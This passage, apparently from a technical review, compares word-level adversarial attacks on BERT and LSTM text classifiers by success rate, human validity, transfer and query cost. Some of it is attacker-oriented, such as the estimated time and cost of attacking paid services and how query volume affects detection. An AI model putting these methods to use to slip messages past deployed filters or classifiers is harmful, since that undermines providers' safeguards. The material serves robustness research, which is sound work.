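Its success rates rose by between 6 and 23 points in all six settings. On SST-2, they reached 90.3% against the BiLSTM and 83.5% against BERT, but validity fell to 59.5% and 56.5%, both significantly lower than the full attack's.

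Multiplying success by validity gives an estimate of how many attacked texts became real adversarial texts. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Attack on SST-2 | BiLSTM: success | BiLSTM: validity | BiLSTM: both | BERT: success | BERT: validity | BERT: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic, original limits | 67.7 | 65.5 | 44 | 66.2 | 74.5 | 49 |
| Genetic, loosened limits | 90.3 | 59.5 | 54 | 83.5 | 56.5 | 47 |
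| Greedy, WordNet | 73.3 | 72.0 | 53 | 64.6 | 66.5 | 43 |
| Swarm, sememes | 93.8 | 70.5 | 66 | 91.2 | 72.0 | 66 |

Loosening the genetic attack's limits raised its success rate against BERT by 17 points but did not produce more valid adversarial texts, because the extra successes were offset by texts that people no longer gave the original label. Against the BiLSTM, the looser limits raised the rate of valid adversarial texts by about ten points.

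This is the best evidence for the sememe and swarm attack as a whole. The attack produced a valid adversarial text for about two-thirds of the sentences it attacked, plus or minus six percentage points given the size of the reading sample, and no other attack in the table came close. The test doesn't show how much the sememes contributed, because the loosened attack also used a different search. A swarm search that finds solutions with fewer swaps may itself preserve more of the meaning.

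Workers read only SST-2 texts, so validity on SNLI is unknown. In one puzzling SNLI example from the paper, the premise describes a woman holding a dog on a leash, and the hypothesis begins "A man is holding a leash". The paper lists the model's original prediction as entailment, which became contradiction after the attack changed "dog" to "canine". Most readers would choose contradiction for both versions. Unless the paper swapped the labels, the attack corrected the model's wrong answer and still counted as a success.

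### Transfer to another model

An altered text transfers if it also fools a model that the attacker never queried. If altered texts transfer, an attacker could search for them on a copy of a public model and use them against a service that limits or monitors queries. Zang and colleagues tested transfer by giving BERT the texts that had fooled the BiLSTM, and vice versa.

BERT correctly labelled 75.8% of the IMDB texts, 64.7% of the SST-2 texts and 59.5% of the SNLI texts that the full attack made to fool the BiLSTM. The BiLSTM correctly labelled 78.4%, 58.1% and 46.9% of those made to fool BERT. Lower accuracy means better transfer, and the full attack's texts transferred better than those of both older attacks in five of the six comparisons. The exception was SNLI from BERT to the BiLSTM, where the greedy attack reduced accuracy to 45.2%. On SST-2, the full attack beat the greedy attack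 by less than one percentage point in both directions.

Most altered texts therefore didn't transfer to the other model, except on SNLI in one direction. Some of those that did had probably just changed their meaning. Predictions were scored against the original label, and the workers gave that label to only 70.5% of the SST-2 texts made against the BiLSTM, while BERT gave it to 64.7%. If BERT and the workers disagreed with the original label on mostly the same texts, there was very little true transfer from the BiLSTM to BERT, but the published figures don't show how far those texts overlap. The gap was wider for texts made against BERT, with 72.0% for the workers and 58.1% for the BiLSTM, so at least some of these texts fooled both models while people still read them as before.

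### Adversarial training with 692 texts

In the last experiment, Zang and colleagues used each attack on the SST-2 training set to make 692 altered texts, a tenth of the set's size. They added these texts to the training data with their original labels, trained a new BiLSTM and attacked it again. The table gives the change in each attack's success rate, in percentage points.

| Attack on the new model | Success before | Trained on genetic texts | Trained on greedy texts | Trained on sememe and swarm texts | Trained on hand-checked sememe and swarm texts |
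|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, genetic | 67.7 | −2.60 | −0.60 | −3.53 | −5.10 |
| WordNet, greedy | 73.3 | −2.67 | −3.50 | −3.13 | −3.53 |
| Sememes, swarm | 93.8 | −1.07 | +0.03 | −2.93 | −4.33 |

Training the model on altered texts produced by the attack protected it only slightly, and the full attack still succeeded on about 91% of sentences. In 2018, Alzantot and colleagues had found no benefit from adding 1,000 altered reviews to 25,000 originals. The later attempt may have done a little better because altered texts made up a larger share of its training data.

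Zang and colleagues conclude that training on texts from their attack improves robustness more than training on texts from the older attacks, even against those older attacks. The table supports this for the genetic attack but not for the greedy one. The greedy attack lost 3.50 points after the classifier was trained on the greedy attack's own texts, and 3.13 points after it was trained on texts from Zang and colleagues' attack.

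The last column comes from 692 sememe and swarm texts that Zang and colleagues selected by hand as valid. These lowered the success rates of all three attacks by a further 0.4 to 1.6 points. Checking the texts could plausibly help, because an altered text whose sentiment has changed has the wrong label in training. If about 70% of the altered training texts were also valid, people would reject the labels of roughly 200 of the 692 unchecked texts. But differences of this size could also come from random variation between training runs, which the paper does not report.

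## What population search costs in queries

Zang and colleagues compared their particle swarm with the genetic algorithm at equal numbers of iterations, but methods that run for the same number of iterations can use very different numbers of queries. Yoo and colleagues counted queries in a 2020 benchmark that ran ten search methods, including both population searches, on the same texts, victim models and search spaces.

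### Why the search space has to stay the same

The benchmark used three search spaces, with substitutes from counter-fitted embeddings, HowNet or WordNet. In all three, a substitute had to be the same part of speech as the original word, and the altered text had to score at least 0.9 for similarity to the original text. The embedding and HowNet spaces measured this with BERTScore, which compares the BERT vectors of the words in two texts. The WordNet space used the similarity between the two texts' sentence vectors. The embedding space also required a similarity of at least 0.9 between each word and its replacement.

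Each search attacked BERT and an LSTM on 1,000 Yelp reviews and 500 MR snippets, and BERT alone on 1,000 SNLI pairs. These five pairs of model and dataset, each tested with three search spaces, make 15 settings. Any wrong label counted as a success, no search could change the same word twice, and the main experiment had no query limit.

A looser search space raises the success rate substantially. Against BERT on Yelp, the same genetic search succeeded on 37.6% of reviews with embeddings, 62.1% with WordNet and 89.3% with HowNet. Even a search that replaced words in random order reached 72.3% with HowNet, 25 points above the best result with embeddings, which came from the particle swarm.

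Yoo and colleagues give examples of published comparisons that did not account for differences in the attacks' constraints. The paper on TextFooler, a greedy attack from 2019, compared it with the genetic attack of 2018, although TextFooler filtered its texts by sentence similarity and the genetic attack used a language model. Another paper claimed that its sampling method beat the genetic attack, but set no constraints to preserve the text's meaning. In *Benchmarking Search Algorithms for Generating NLP Adversarial Examples*, TextAttack's developers advise users not to compare the library's ready-made attacks directly, for the same reason.

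### The genetic attack's 6,160 queries

With the settings that Alzantot and colleagues published, the attack builds its first population by mutating the original text 60 times. Each mutation tries four substitutes on the victim model, so the first population takes 60 × 4 = 240 queries.

In each generation, the attack measures the fitness of 60 copies and then mutates 59 children, again with four substitutes each. That makes 60 + 59 × 4 = 296 queries. Over 20 generations, the ceiling is

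60 × 4 + 20 × (60 + 59 × 4) = 6,160 queries.

The number of queries grows with generations × population × substitutes per word. It does not depend on the length of the text, because a mutation changes one randomly chosen word and so takes four queries in either a long review or a short sentence. With 12 substitutes per word, a realistic figure for HowNet, the maximum is 16,080 queries.

Many of these queries are repeats. A mutation scores four candidate texts and keeps the best, and the later fitness check then submits that same text again. An attacker who stores every result can skip the fitness checks, which lowers the maximum to 4,960 queries. The published loop also uses 236 queries at the end to breed 59 children that it never checks for success.

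The TextAttack version can exceed the ceiling. If the first word its mutation step tries brings no gain, the step tries others, and it may go through every replaceable word in the text before stopping. It also submits each child to the classifier once between crossover and mutation. According to TextAttack's *Goal Functions API Reference*, the library by default stores up to about a million results and sets no limit on queries, though users can set one.

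### The swarm and its rivals

In the benchmark, the swarm's mutation step tests every substitute for every word, so a single mutation of a 100-word text with four substitutes per word takes up to 400 queries instead of four. Sixty particles mutating in each of 20 iterations could therefore make 480,000 queries.

TextAttack saves some queries at the start by scanning the original text once, which takes 400 queries in this example, and drawing all 60 particles from the result. Heavily altered texts also mutate less often, which helps keep the total below the ceiling, but the number of queries still grows with the length of the text.

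The benchmark's other methods work on one or a few texts at a time. Greedy and beam search test every substitute at every position before each swap. Greedy search by word importance instead ranks the words once, for example by deleting each one and measuring how much the probability of the correct label falls. It then goes down the ranking, replacing each word with its best substitute.

The next table shows how each method's query count grows with the number of words W, substitutes per word T, population size p and generations g. The last column gives the maximum query count for the 100-word text with four substitutes per word, if at most 20 words may change.

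| Search | Growth in queries | Ceiling in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy by word importance | W × T | 180 |
| Greedy | W² × T | 7,240 |
| Beam search with 8 texts | 8 × W² × T | 55,120 |
| Genetic | g × p × T | 6,160 |
| Swarm | g × p × W × T | about 480,000 |

Queries in greedy and beam search can grow with the square of text length because a longer text has more positions to scan at each step and may also need more steps. On very long texts, the genetic search can therefore need fewer queries than either. A greedy search that makes k changes needs about k × W × T queries, and the genetic search needs at most about 1,200 × T, so in a 100-word review the greedy search reaches that maximum at about twelve changes.

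### Long reviews

The table below shows the results against BERT on Yelp. Each cell gives the success rate in percent, then the average number of queries per successful attack.

| Search | Embeddings | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy by word importance (deletion) | 33.7 / 189 | 91.9 / 364 | 54.3 / 238 |
| Greedy | 39.5 / 810 | 93.2 / 3,668 | 63.2 / 1,480 |
| Beam search with 8 texts | 42.7 / 5,546 | 95.6 / 19,810 | 67.3 / 9,674 |
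| Genetic | 37.6 / 5,098 | 89.3 / 11,015 | 62.1 / 8,257 |
| Swarm | 47.2 / 20,279 | 96.6 / 62,346 | 74.9 / 28,971 |

With HowNet substitutes, the genetic search used 30 times as many queries as the deletion ranking and succeeded less often. The swarm had the highest success rate, 4.7 points above the deletion ranking, but used 171 times as many queries.

Particle swarm search has a larger advantage in the stricter search spaces. It beat the deletion ranking by 13.5 points with embeddings and by 20.6 points with WordNet, but used more than 100 times as many queries. HowNet offers so many substitutes that almost any search succeeds, which leaves little room for improvement.

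The averages leave out failed attacks, so they understate the queries every method needs in the embedding space, where most attacks failed. If a failed attack takes as many queries as a successful one, the genetic search needs about 13,600 queries for each review it attacks successfully, and the deletion ranking needs about 560. The true figures are probably higher, because a failed attack has to run to its end.

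The extra queries did not lead to smaller changes either. On the Yelp reviews where every search method fooled BERT, beam search with HowNet changed 2.4% of the words, the genetic search 4.2% and the swarm 6.1%.

### Short texts

The only advantage of population searches over greedy and beam search is that their number of queries doesn't grow with the square of the text's length, and they lose this advantage on short texts. The following results are also for BERT and use the same format.

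| Search | MR, embeddings | MR, HowNet | SNLI, embeddings | SNLI, HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy by word importance (deletion) | 17.0 / 29 | 53.6 / 59 | 18.5 / 22 | 84.8 / 47 |
| Greedy | 20.6 / 35 | 78.6 / 214 | 19.8 / 7 | 87.3 / 77 |
| Beam search with 8 texts | 21.8 / 175 | 81.2 / 632 | 20.1 / 18 | 89.4 / 125 |
| Genetic | 21.8 / 516 | 80.0 / 1,670 | 20.0 / 78 | 89.0 / 477 |
| Swarm | 21.8 / 2,413 | 82.4 / 2,039 | 20.1 / 1,248 | 89.1 / 398 |

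On the MR snippets with HowNet, the genetic search beat the deletion ranking by 26 points, and the swarm beat it by 29. Plain greedy search closed nearly all of this gap with 214 queries, about an eighth as many as the genetic search used. A better ranking from the greedy attack PWWS, which accounts for how much each word's best substitute would change the output, also helped, reaching 73.6% with 205 queries.

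On SNLI with embeddings, plain greedy search used even fewer queries than the deletion ranking, because the ranking uses one query per word before the attack tries any substitute. Greedy search begins by scoring every permitted swap, so its average of seven queries means that a typical hypothesis on which it succeeded had at most about seven such swaps. Even if each swap affects a different word, seven swaps can produce only 2^7 − 1 = 127 altered texts. The swarm averaged 1,248 queries, about ten times that number. A few longer hypotheses may have raised the average, but the swarm must often have submitted the same texts again.

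With HowNet, by contrast, the swarm needed fewer queries than the genetic search on SNLI, and on MR when attacking the LSTM. This is probably because the swarm starts with a single scan that tests every one-word change. For a nine-word hypothesis with 12 substitutes per word, the scan takes 108 queries. The genetic search needs up to 720 queries for its first population and may still miss the best position because it picks words at random.

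### The swarm compared with beam search

Yoo and colleagues found that the swarm and beam search with eight texts were the two most successful methods overall. On average, the swarm needed 6.3 times as many queries as beam search, and its success rate was 1.2 percentage points higher. The 6.3 average excludes SNLI with embeddings, where the swarm used 69 times as many queries, and including it raises the average to 10.8.

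In the six Yelp settings, the swarm used about three times as many queries as beam search, and its success rate was 2.8 points higher on average. In the nine settings with short texts, it used about eight times as many queries even without the outlier, but the mean difference in success rate was only 0.1 points.

A wider beam would probably not have matched the particle swarm on Yelp. Widening the beam from four texts to eight roughly doubled the queries against BERT but raised the success rate by only 0.7 points with embeddings and 1.4 with WordNet. The swarm's success rate was still 4.5 and 7.6 points higher, respectively. This may be because beam search never reverses a swap. Each swap tends to make the text less similar to the original, and a text close to the 0.9 similarity threshold has few permitted swaps left. A particle can restore an original word and then make a more effective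 swap elsewhere.

The genetic search almost never had a higher success rate than beam search, and it used more queries in 11 of the 15 settings. The four settings in which it used fewer were all on Yelp.

### Success under a fixed budget

The average number of queries per successful attack does not show how often attacks succeed when queries are limited. Yoo and colleagues therefore also measured success under caps of up to 20,000 queries per text on Yelp and 3,000 on MR and SNLI.

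On Yelp and MR, the methods that rank words succeeded on many texts within a few queries. Greedy and beam search overtook them as the budget grew, while the genetic and particle-swarm searches lagged behind. A population search is slow to start. With the 2018 settings, the genetic attack makes 240 queries before it first selects parents, which is more than a typical successful attack with the deletion ranking and embeddings needs in total, even on a long review.

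Methods that need no queries to rank words, including random order, did better at the smallest query budgets. At slightly larger budgets, deletion ranking outperformed random order, so the order in which a search replaces words matters. On SNLI, ranking did not help enough to justify the queries it used, and other methods did better with a small budget.

Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and greedy search by word importance for texts longer than a few sentences. They suggest particle-swarm search only as an alternative to beam search on long texts when the number of queries doesn't matter.

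### The check after crossover

Yoo and colleagues added a constraint check after crossover and after the swarm's moves, which keeps the population searches from returning texts that the other methods aren't allowed to use. For example, if two parents have similarity scores of 0.93 and 0.92, a child that inherits swaps from both may fall below a threshold of 0.9.

The check uses no queries, because the attacker computes the similarity scores without the victim model. It should still lower success rates, because some of the children it rejects would have fooled the model. When every retry fails, the genetic search keeps a parent instead, and TextAttack's swarm leaves the particle where it was. The search then combines fewer swaps per generation, so it may also need more generations, and therefore more queries, to reach the same result.

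Yoo and colleagues report no run without the check, so the size of these effects is unknown. They are probably small on SNLI with embeddings, where few combinations exist, and larger on Yelp, where successful texts contain more swaps. TextAttack's ready-made version of the 2018 attack behaves differently because it switches the check off. The benchmark's figures therefore describe the genetic search method under common rules, and the 2018 attack as published might do better or worse.

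### Local search

Later researchers have tried to match the success of population searches with fewer queries. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, extended greedy search so that it can revise earlier substitutions. At each step, their local search considers replacing an unchanged word, restoring an original word, or exchanging one substitute for another. It makes the change that raises the fitness most and stops when no change raises it.

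Only the search method was replaced in the original swarm and genetic attacks. The texts had 10 to 100 words, and at most 25% of the words could change. Each table cell gives the success rate in percent and the average number of queries.

| Setting | Population search | Local search |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm, IMDB, BiLSTM | 99.84 / 3,613 | 99.93 / 2,220 |
| Swarm, IMDB, BERT | 94.78 / 5,375 | 94.16 / 4,332 |
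| Swarm, SST-2, BiLSTM | 93.71 / 1,269 | 94.07 / 295 |
| Swarm, SST-2, BERT | 89.40 / 1,642 | 89.57 / 344 |
| Swarm, SNLI, BiLSTM | 72.83 / 2,931 | 74.71 / 246 |
| Swarm, SNLI, BERT | 76.39 / 2,151 | 76.43 / 233 |
| Genetic, IMDB, LSTM | 94.63 / 2,257 | 99.33 / 665 |
| Genetic, SNLI, feed-forward network | 33.77 / 2,989 | 42.81 / 128 |

Liu and colleagues write that local search reduced queries by an order of magnitude in six of these eight settings. Their figures support that only for the three SNLI settings, where queries fell by factors of 9 to 23. The other three reductions they count are between three- and fivefold. On IMDB, local search used 39% fewer queries than the swarm against the BiLSTM and 19% fewer against BERT, where its success rate was also slightly lower. It still matched or beat the success rates of both population searches in nearly every setting, with fewer queries.

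In the same paper, Liu and colleagues tested whether the fitness function is submodular, meaning that the benefit of each new swap can only shrink as other swaps accumulate. Greedy methods have strong guarantees for such functions. Of 300 texts from three datasets, the fitness function was submodular for only one text. Each of the other 299 therefore has some swap that helps more once another is in place.

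Such interactions may not often trap a simple search. Yoo and colleagues suspect that the problem is approximately submodular for transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT, which would explain why greedy search does so well against them. The guarantee that Liu and colleagues prove helps little in practice, because even for submodular functions the guaranteed fitness is at best half of the highest possible. If the best permitted text gives the target label a probability of 0.9, the search might stop at 0.45 and fail.

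### Bayesian optimization

The attack in Lee, Moon and colleagues' *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* (2022) replaces some queries with calculation on the attacker's own computer. It fits a statistical model to the texts it has already submitted and uses the model to estimate the scores of texts it hasn't. It then submits the most promising ones and updates the model.

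The estimates depend on how similar two texts are. Each position i at which they differ multiplies the similarity by exp(−1/β_i), and the attack learns β_i from earlier results. If β is 0.5 for "dreadful" and 5 for "cinema", changing "dreadful" multiplies the similarity by 0.14, while changing "cinema" multiplies it by 0.82. The attack therefore learns which words matter as it searches, without a separate ranking step. It divides long texts into blocks to keep the calculation manageable, and after a success it looks for a version with fewer changes.

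With HowNet substitutes, the new attack matched the particle-swarm attack's 100% success rate against BERT on IMDB, using an average of 352 queries instead of 113,343. On Yelp, both succeeded on 98.8% of texts, but the new attack used 283 queries and the swarm attack 86,611. The difference was smaller on the MR snippets, where the new attack used 403 queries against BERT and the swarm attack 6,299.

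The 300-fold reduction in queries reflects the swarm's heavy query use more than the merits of Bayesian optimization. In the same paper, a greedy attack that ranked words using few queries succeeded on 98.7% of IMDB reviews with 640 queries, although it needed extra models trained on other classification data.

The particle swarm attack on BERT used about 20 times as many queries on IMDB in Lee and colleagues' experiments as in Liu and colleagues'. Liu and colleagues excluded reviews longer than 100 words, while some of the texts Lee and colleagues attacked had several hundred. The implementations may also differ. Query counts from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

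### Paid services and adversarial training

Lee and colleagues write that Google's and Amazon's commercial text-analysis services return scores, but that time and money limit the number of queries. *TextHoaxer*, a paper on hard-label attacks, also describes query budgets in real applications as usually tight.

Suppose a service accepts ten texts per second and charges one dollar per thousand. At the average query counts for BERT on Yelp with HowNet, a successful swarm attack on one review would take an hour and 44 minutes and cost $62. A genetic attack would take 18 minutes and cost $11, and the deletion ranking would take 36 seconds and cost 36 cents. For 1,000 reviews, the swarm would take 72 days and the deletion ranking ten hours. The provider would also be much more likely to notice 62,000 versions of one review than 364.

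Someone who only needs to get a single message past a filter might accept the number of queries a genetic attack needs. A particle-swarm attack is harder to justify, unless the permitted changes are so restrictive that searches using fewer queries fail.

In adversarial training, the developer owns the victim model and pays no fee per query, but needs altered versions of thousands of texts. At the speed that Alzantot and colleagues measured on IMDB, altering the 1,000 reviews they used for training would have taken about 12 hours, and altering all 25,000 training reviews would have taken nearly 13 days. Repeating the search as the model changes would multiply that time. Yoo and colleagues therefore suggest that a faster search may be better for adversarial training even if it succeeds less often.

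The number of queries is only a rough guide to training time. A developer can run many texts through the model at once, and TextAttack uses batches of 32 by default. Batching suits population searches, which have dozens of texts ready at the same time, but it also speeds up the scans in greedy and local search. Reducing the number of queries saves no time on a slow language model or similarity check unless the attack also checks fewer candidate texts.

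## A genetic attack that sees only the predicted label

The population searches covered so far all rank altered texts by the victim model's probabilities. Under hard-label access, the attacker sees only the predicted label, so no swap appears to help until that label changes.

A genetic algorithm can't do much with only the predicted label. Suppose the fitness is 1 when the model gives a wrong label and 0 when it gives the right one. Most or all of the 60 copies in the first population of the 2018 attack, each with one word changed, then score 0. A text scores higher than the others only once the attack has succeeded, so until then there is no basis for selecting one copy over another or for choosing among the mutation step's four candidate words.

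Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, got around this by reversing the search. Their attack first finds any altered text that the model mislabels, even one with far too many changes, and then works back towards the original. The fitness is the text's similarity to the original, which the attacker can calculate without the victim model. The label only decides whether a text may stay in the search. Formally, the attack looks for the altered text x′ that maximises

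Sim(x, x′) + δ(x′),

where δ(x′) is 0 if the victim model gives x′ a wrong label and −∞ if it gives the right one. Any wrong label will do. The similarity comes from the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a whole text into one vector, so that the attack can compare two texts by the angle between their vectors.

An attacker also learns more from labels once it has a text that fools the classifier. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *TextHacker* that swapping words in an original text seldom changes the label, whereas swapping words in a text that already fools the classifier often changes the label back. Each time the label changes back, the attacker learns that the swapped word mattered.

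### Random swaps until the label changes

The attack picks 30% of the word positions at random. It replaces the words there with random synonyms one at a time, querying the victim model after each swap and stopping as soon as the label changes. This allows up to six swaps in a 20-word film snippet and about 64 in an IMDB review of average length (215 words).

The synonyms are the 50 nearest neighbours of the original word in the counter-fitted embeddings, minus those with a different part of speech. Unlike the 2018 attack, this one has no distance limit or language model, so it can choose from many more words, including more bad ones. In one published example, it changed "computer" to "machinery" in a question about antivirus programs.

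The 30% limit doesn't match the reported figures. Before the later steps, the SNLI texts made against BERT had an average of 34.6% of their words changed. Rounding up could explain this for short hypotheses, since three words out of eight is 37.5%. It can't explain a result from *HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which used the same kind of random start. Its starting texts had 43.5% of their words changed on a set of news items that average 43 words. In practice, the attack seems to keep swapping words past 30%.

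### Restoring the original words

The random start usually changes many words that did not contribute to the new label. To remove these swaps, the attack restores each original word with all the other swaps still in place and queries the victim model. It rules out any word whose restoration brings back the correct label, and sorts the rest by how similar the text is to the original with that word restored. Then, starting from the full altered text, it restores the words cumulatively in that order. When a restoration brings back the correct label, the attack undoes it and ends the step.

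This example is invented, including the labels and similarities. A classifier correctly rates this 20-word review as positive: "A warm and very funny film whose clever script and lively cast more than make up for its slow start". The attack changes "funny" to "comical", "film" to "movie", "clever" to "crafty", "lively" to "boisterous" and "slow" to "sluggish". After the fifth swap the label becomes negative, and the text's similarity to the original is 0.62. The table shows what happens when the attack restores one word at a time.

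| Restored word | Similarity to the original | Label |
|---|---|---|
| funny | 0.71 | negative |
| clever | 0.70 | positive |
| lively | 0.68 | negative |
| slow | 0.66 | negative |
| film | 0.64 | negative |

The attack rules out restoring "clever" because that makes the label positive again. It restores "funny" and then "lively", and the label stays negative. Restoring "slow" as well makes the label positive, so the attack puts "sluggish" back and stops. The result is "A warm and very funny movie whose crafty script and lively cast more than make up for its sluggish start". Three words differ from the original instead of five. The whole process takes 13 queries: five for the swaps, five for the single restorations and three for the final sequence.

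"Slow" passed the test on its own but failed once two other words were back, because every restored word can bring the text closer to the point where the label changes. The attack also never tried "film", although restoring it might have done no harm. Liu and colleagues criticise the fixed order because each restored word changes how much similarity the others would add, so an order calculated once soon becomes inaccurate. HQA-Attack recalculates the similarities after every restored word, and if the best choice brings back the correct label, it tries the next best, so in the example it would have gone on to "film". However, the number of queries it makes can grow with the square of the number of changed words.

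### Evolving texts that already succeed

The genetic algorithm starts from the partly restored text, and its mutation step tries to restore more of the original. To mutate a text at one position, the attack first puts the original word back and keeps it if the label stays wrong. Otherwise it tries every synonym of the original word and chooses, from the texts the model still mislabels, the one most similar to the original text. It accepts this choice only if it is at least as similar to the original as the text was before the mutation. In the example, a mutation at "movie" would probably restore "film", and one at "sluggish" might find a closer synonym of "slow".

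The first population contains one mutated copy for each word that is still swapped. Maheshwary and colleagues set the population size to 30, but the three swapped words in the example would give only three copies. An SNLI hypothesis often has just one swapped word left at this point, and crossover then has no second copy to combine with the first.

In each generation, the attack carries the text most similar to the original unchanged into the next generation and draws two parents. The chance of drawing a text is proportional to exp(similarity), which only slightly favors more similar texts. A text with a similarity of 0.9 is only 1.1 times as likely to be drawn as one with 0.8. The same two parents produce all 29 children, and each word of a child comes from either parent with equal probability. The 2018 attack drew new parents for every child, so it could pass on swaps from many more texts.

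Suppose one parent has the original word "film" restored and the other has a milder word in place of "sluggish". Crossover can combine both changes in a child that is closer to the original than either parent, but that child may no longer fool the model. The attack therefore queries the model on each child and discards those that fail. It apparently also discards those less similar to the original than the best text so far. It then mutates each remaining child at one position, chosen at random from those swapped initially, unless the original word is already there. The search runs for at most 100 generations and mutates each position at most 25 times.

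Maheshwary and colleagues set no query budget and report no query counts, but their settings imply a maximum. One mutation can take 51 queries, one for the original word and 50 for its synonyms, so 25 mutations at each of k positions take at most 1,275 × k queries. Checking 29 children in each of 100 generations adds 2,900. The maximum is therefore 6,725 queries for three swapped words and 19,475 for 13, a typical number for an IMDB review after the restoring step. The maximum for the 2018 attack was 6,160.

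The 2018 attack also stops at its first success, whereas this one starts with a success and has no natural end. One advantage is that an attacker who runs out of queries still has a text that the model misclassifies. The attack could also avoid many of its queries. Computing similarity takes no queries, so the mutation step could submit the synonyms from most to least similar, stop at the first that keeps the label wrong, and still choose the same word.

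### What each step contributes

Maheshwary and colleagues also ran the attack on BERT with some of the attack's steps removed. Each cell gives the modification rate in percent, then the average similarity to the original.

| Steps after the random swaps | IMDB | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1 / 0.60 | 24.3 / 0.57 | 34.6 / 0.22 |
| Restoring only | 6.0 / 0.80 | 9.7 / 0.74 | 21.0 / 0.26 |
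| Genetic algorithm only | 4.2 / 0.81 | 7.2 / 0.74 | 18.0 / 0.37 |
| Both | 3.1 / 0.89 | 6.7 / 0.80 | 16.7 / 0.45 |

For a 215-word review, these averages mean about 43 swapped words after the random start, 13 after the restoring step and seven at the end. The restoring step reverses most of the swaps, using about two queries per swapped word. Without it, the genetic algorithm was at least five times slower.

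The experiment doesn't show that the attack needs a population, because the paper doesn't compare it with applying the same mutation step repeatedly to a single text. Yu and colleagues came closer to such a test by replacing parts of their own attack with parts of this one and running it against BERT on IMDB. The modification rate rose from 3.4% to 3.7% with the older crossover and to 6.1% with the older mutation. How an attack changes single words therefore seems to matter much more than how it combines texts.

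### The comparison with score access

The experiments covered five classification datasets, including IMDB, MR and Yelp, and two for natural language inference. For classification, the victim models were BERT, an LSTM and a CNN. For inference, they were BERT and two older networks, InferSent and ESIM. Maheshwary and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each dataset and discarded results with more than 25% of the words changed. The accuracies before and after the attack imply a success rate of roughly 90% or more in every setting.

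The next table compares the attack with the two population searches that use probabilities. Each cell gives the success rate, then the modification rate, both in percent.

| Victim model, dataset | Hard-label genetic attack | Genetic attack of 2018 | Sememe and swarm attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, IMDB | 99.8 / 2.9 | 97.0 / 14.7 | 100.0 / 3.7 |
| BERT, IMDB | 98.9 / 3.1 | not given | 98.7 / 3.7 |
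| InferSent, SNLI | 96.6 / 17.7 | 70.0 / 23.0 | 73.4 / 11.7 |
| BERT, SNLI | 94.8 / 16.7 | not given | 78.9 / 11.7 |

Maheshwary and colleagues write that their attack succeeds 10% more often than the particle-swarm attack and changes fewer words. The four differences in success rate average about ten points, but on IMDB the two attacks succeed almost equally often. The whole gain comes from SNLI, where the new attack changed more words than the particle-swarm attack.

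The attacks had different search spaces and budgets. The older attacks' figures are the same as those in their own papers, so Maheshwary and colleagues probably copied them instead of running the attacks again. The 70% for the 2018 attack comes from a simple feed-forward network, although the table lists it under InferSent. The swarm attack used only texts of 10 to 100 words and had an average of 11 to 14 substitutes per word, compared with up to 50 for the label-only attack.

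The goals were different too. On SNLI, the older attacks had to produce a particular wrong label, while the new one could produce either wrong label. A published example from a similar dataset shows how this helps. In the premise, larger ski resorts are 90 minutes away, and the attack changed "ski resorts" to "skating resorts" in the hypothesis. The model's answer changed from entailment to neutral, which counts as a success even though neutral is arguably correct.

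The paper also compares the hard-label attack with TextFooler, a greedy attack, in 24 combinations of dataset and victim model. The hard-label attack left the model with lower accuracy in 18 combinations and changed fewer words in 23. Against BERT on MR, for example, it reduced accuracy to 7.4% by changing 10.7% of the words, while TextFooler reduced accuracy to 11.5% by changing 16.7%. Accuracy was higher than under TextFooler in four combinations, although Maheshwary and colleagues claim that it was at least 32% lower across all datasets and models.

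TextFooler rejects altered texts that are too dissimilar to the original, whereas the hard-label attack sets no minimum similarity. TextFooler also uses fairly few queries, averaging 110 on MR and 733 on IMDB according to Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) in *LBA*. The hard-label attack may therefore have needed many more queries to make fewer changes.

When people labelled a sample of the altered texts, 96% of those from IMDB and 92% of those from SNLI kept their original label. The SNLI figure is surprisingly high for texts with an average similarity of only 0.45. The paper doesn't report how many people took part.

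The IMDB texts transferred poorly. The CNN still correctly labelled 85.0% of the texts made against BERT, and the LSTM 86.9%, only three or four points below their accuracy on ordinary reviews. Poor transfer would be expected from a search that undoes every change not needed to fool its own victim model.

### Later attacks under fixed budgets

Most later hard-label attacks keep the random start but replace the genetic algorithm. Attacks that start from the same texts have the same success rate, so they are compared on how close they get to the original text within the query limit.

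*TextHoaxer* improves a single text. It records the difference between each swapped word's vector and the original word's, makes small random changes to these differences and moves in the directions that raise the similarity. It then inserts the synonyms closest to the resulting vectors. With 1,000 queries, its texts were more similar to the originals than those of the genetic attack in all the reported tests, and they contained fewer changes. On MR with BERT, its similarity was 67.3%, compared with 62.5% for the genetic attack, and its modification rate was 11.9%, compared with 14.5%. People who ranked the texts by similarity gave the two attacks the same average rank.

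Whether the genetic attack or TextHoaxer produces texts more similar to the originals depends on the experiment. In *SSPAttack*, Liu, Xu and colleagues tested another attack that keeps only one text, and found that the genetic attack's texts were more similar than TextHoaxer's on four of the five classification datasets. HQA-Attack's results put TextHoaxer ahead again, but they repeat most of the figures from TextHoaxer's own paper, so they are not independent support.

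TextHacker keeps a population of only four texts. Its fitness is the share of words that remain unchanged, which is much faster to calculate than a sentence similarity. It also keeps a table of weights for positions and synonyms. When a word is swapped out, its weight falls if the label stays wrong, because the word can't have mattered much, and rises if the correct label returns. The weights guide both the choice of swaps and the crossover.

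Yu and colleagues compared attacks with and without score access, allowing both 2,000 queries for classification and 500 for inference. The table gives their success rates against BERT, in percent, when they could change at most 25% of the words.

| Attack | Access | IMDB | MR | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack of 2018 | scores | 50.9 | 65.6 | 67.2 |
| Particle swarm | scores | 60.3 | 74.4 | 70.7 |
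| Hard-label genetic attack | label only | 77.0 | 65.8 | 57.2 |
| TextHacker | label only | 81.5 | 73.1 | 70.3 |

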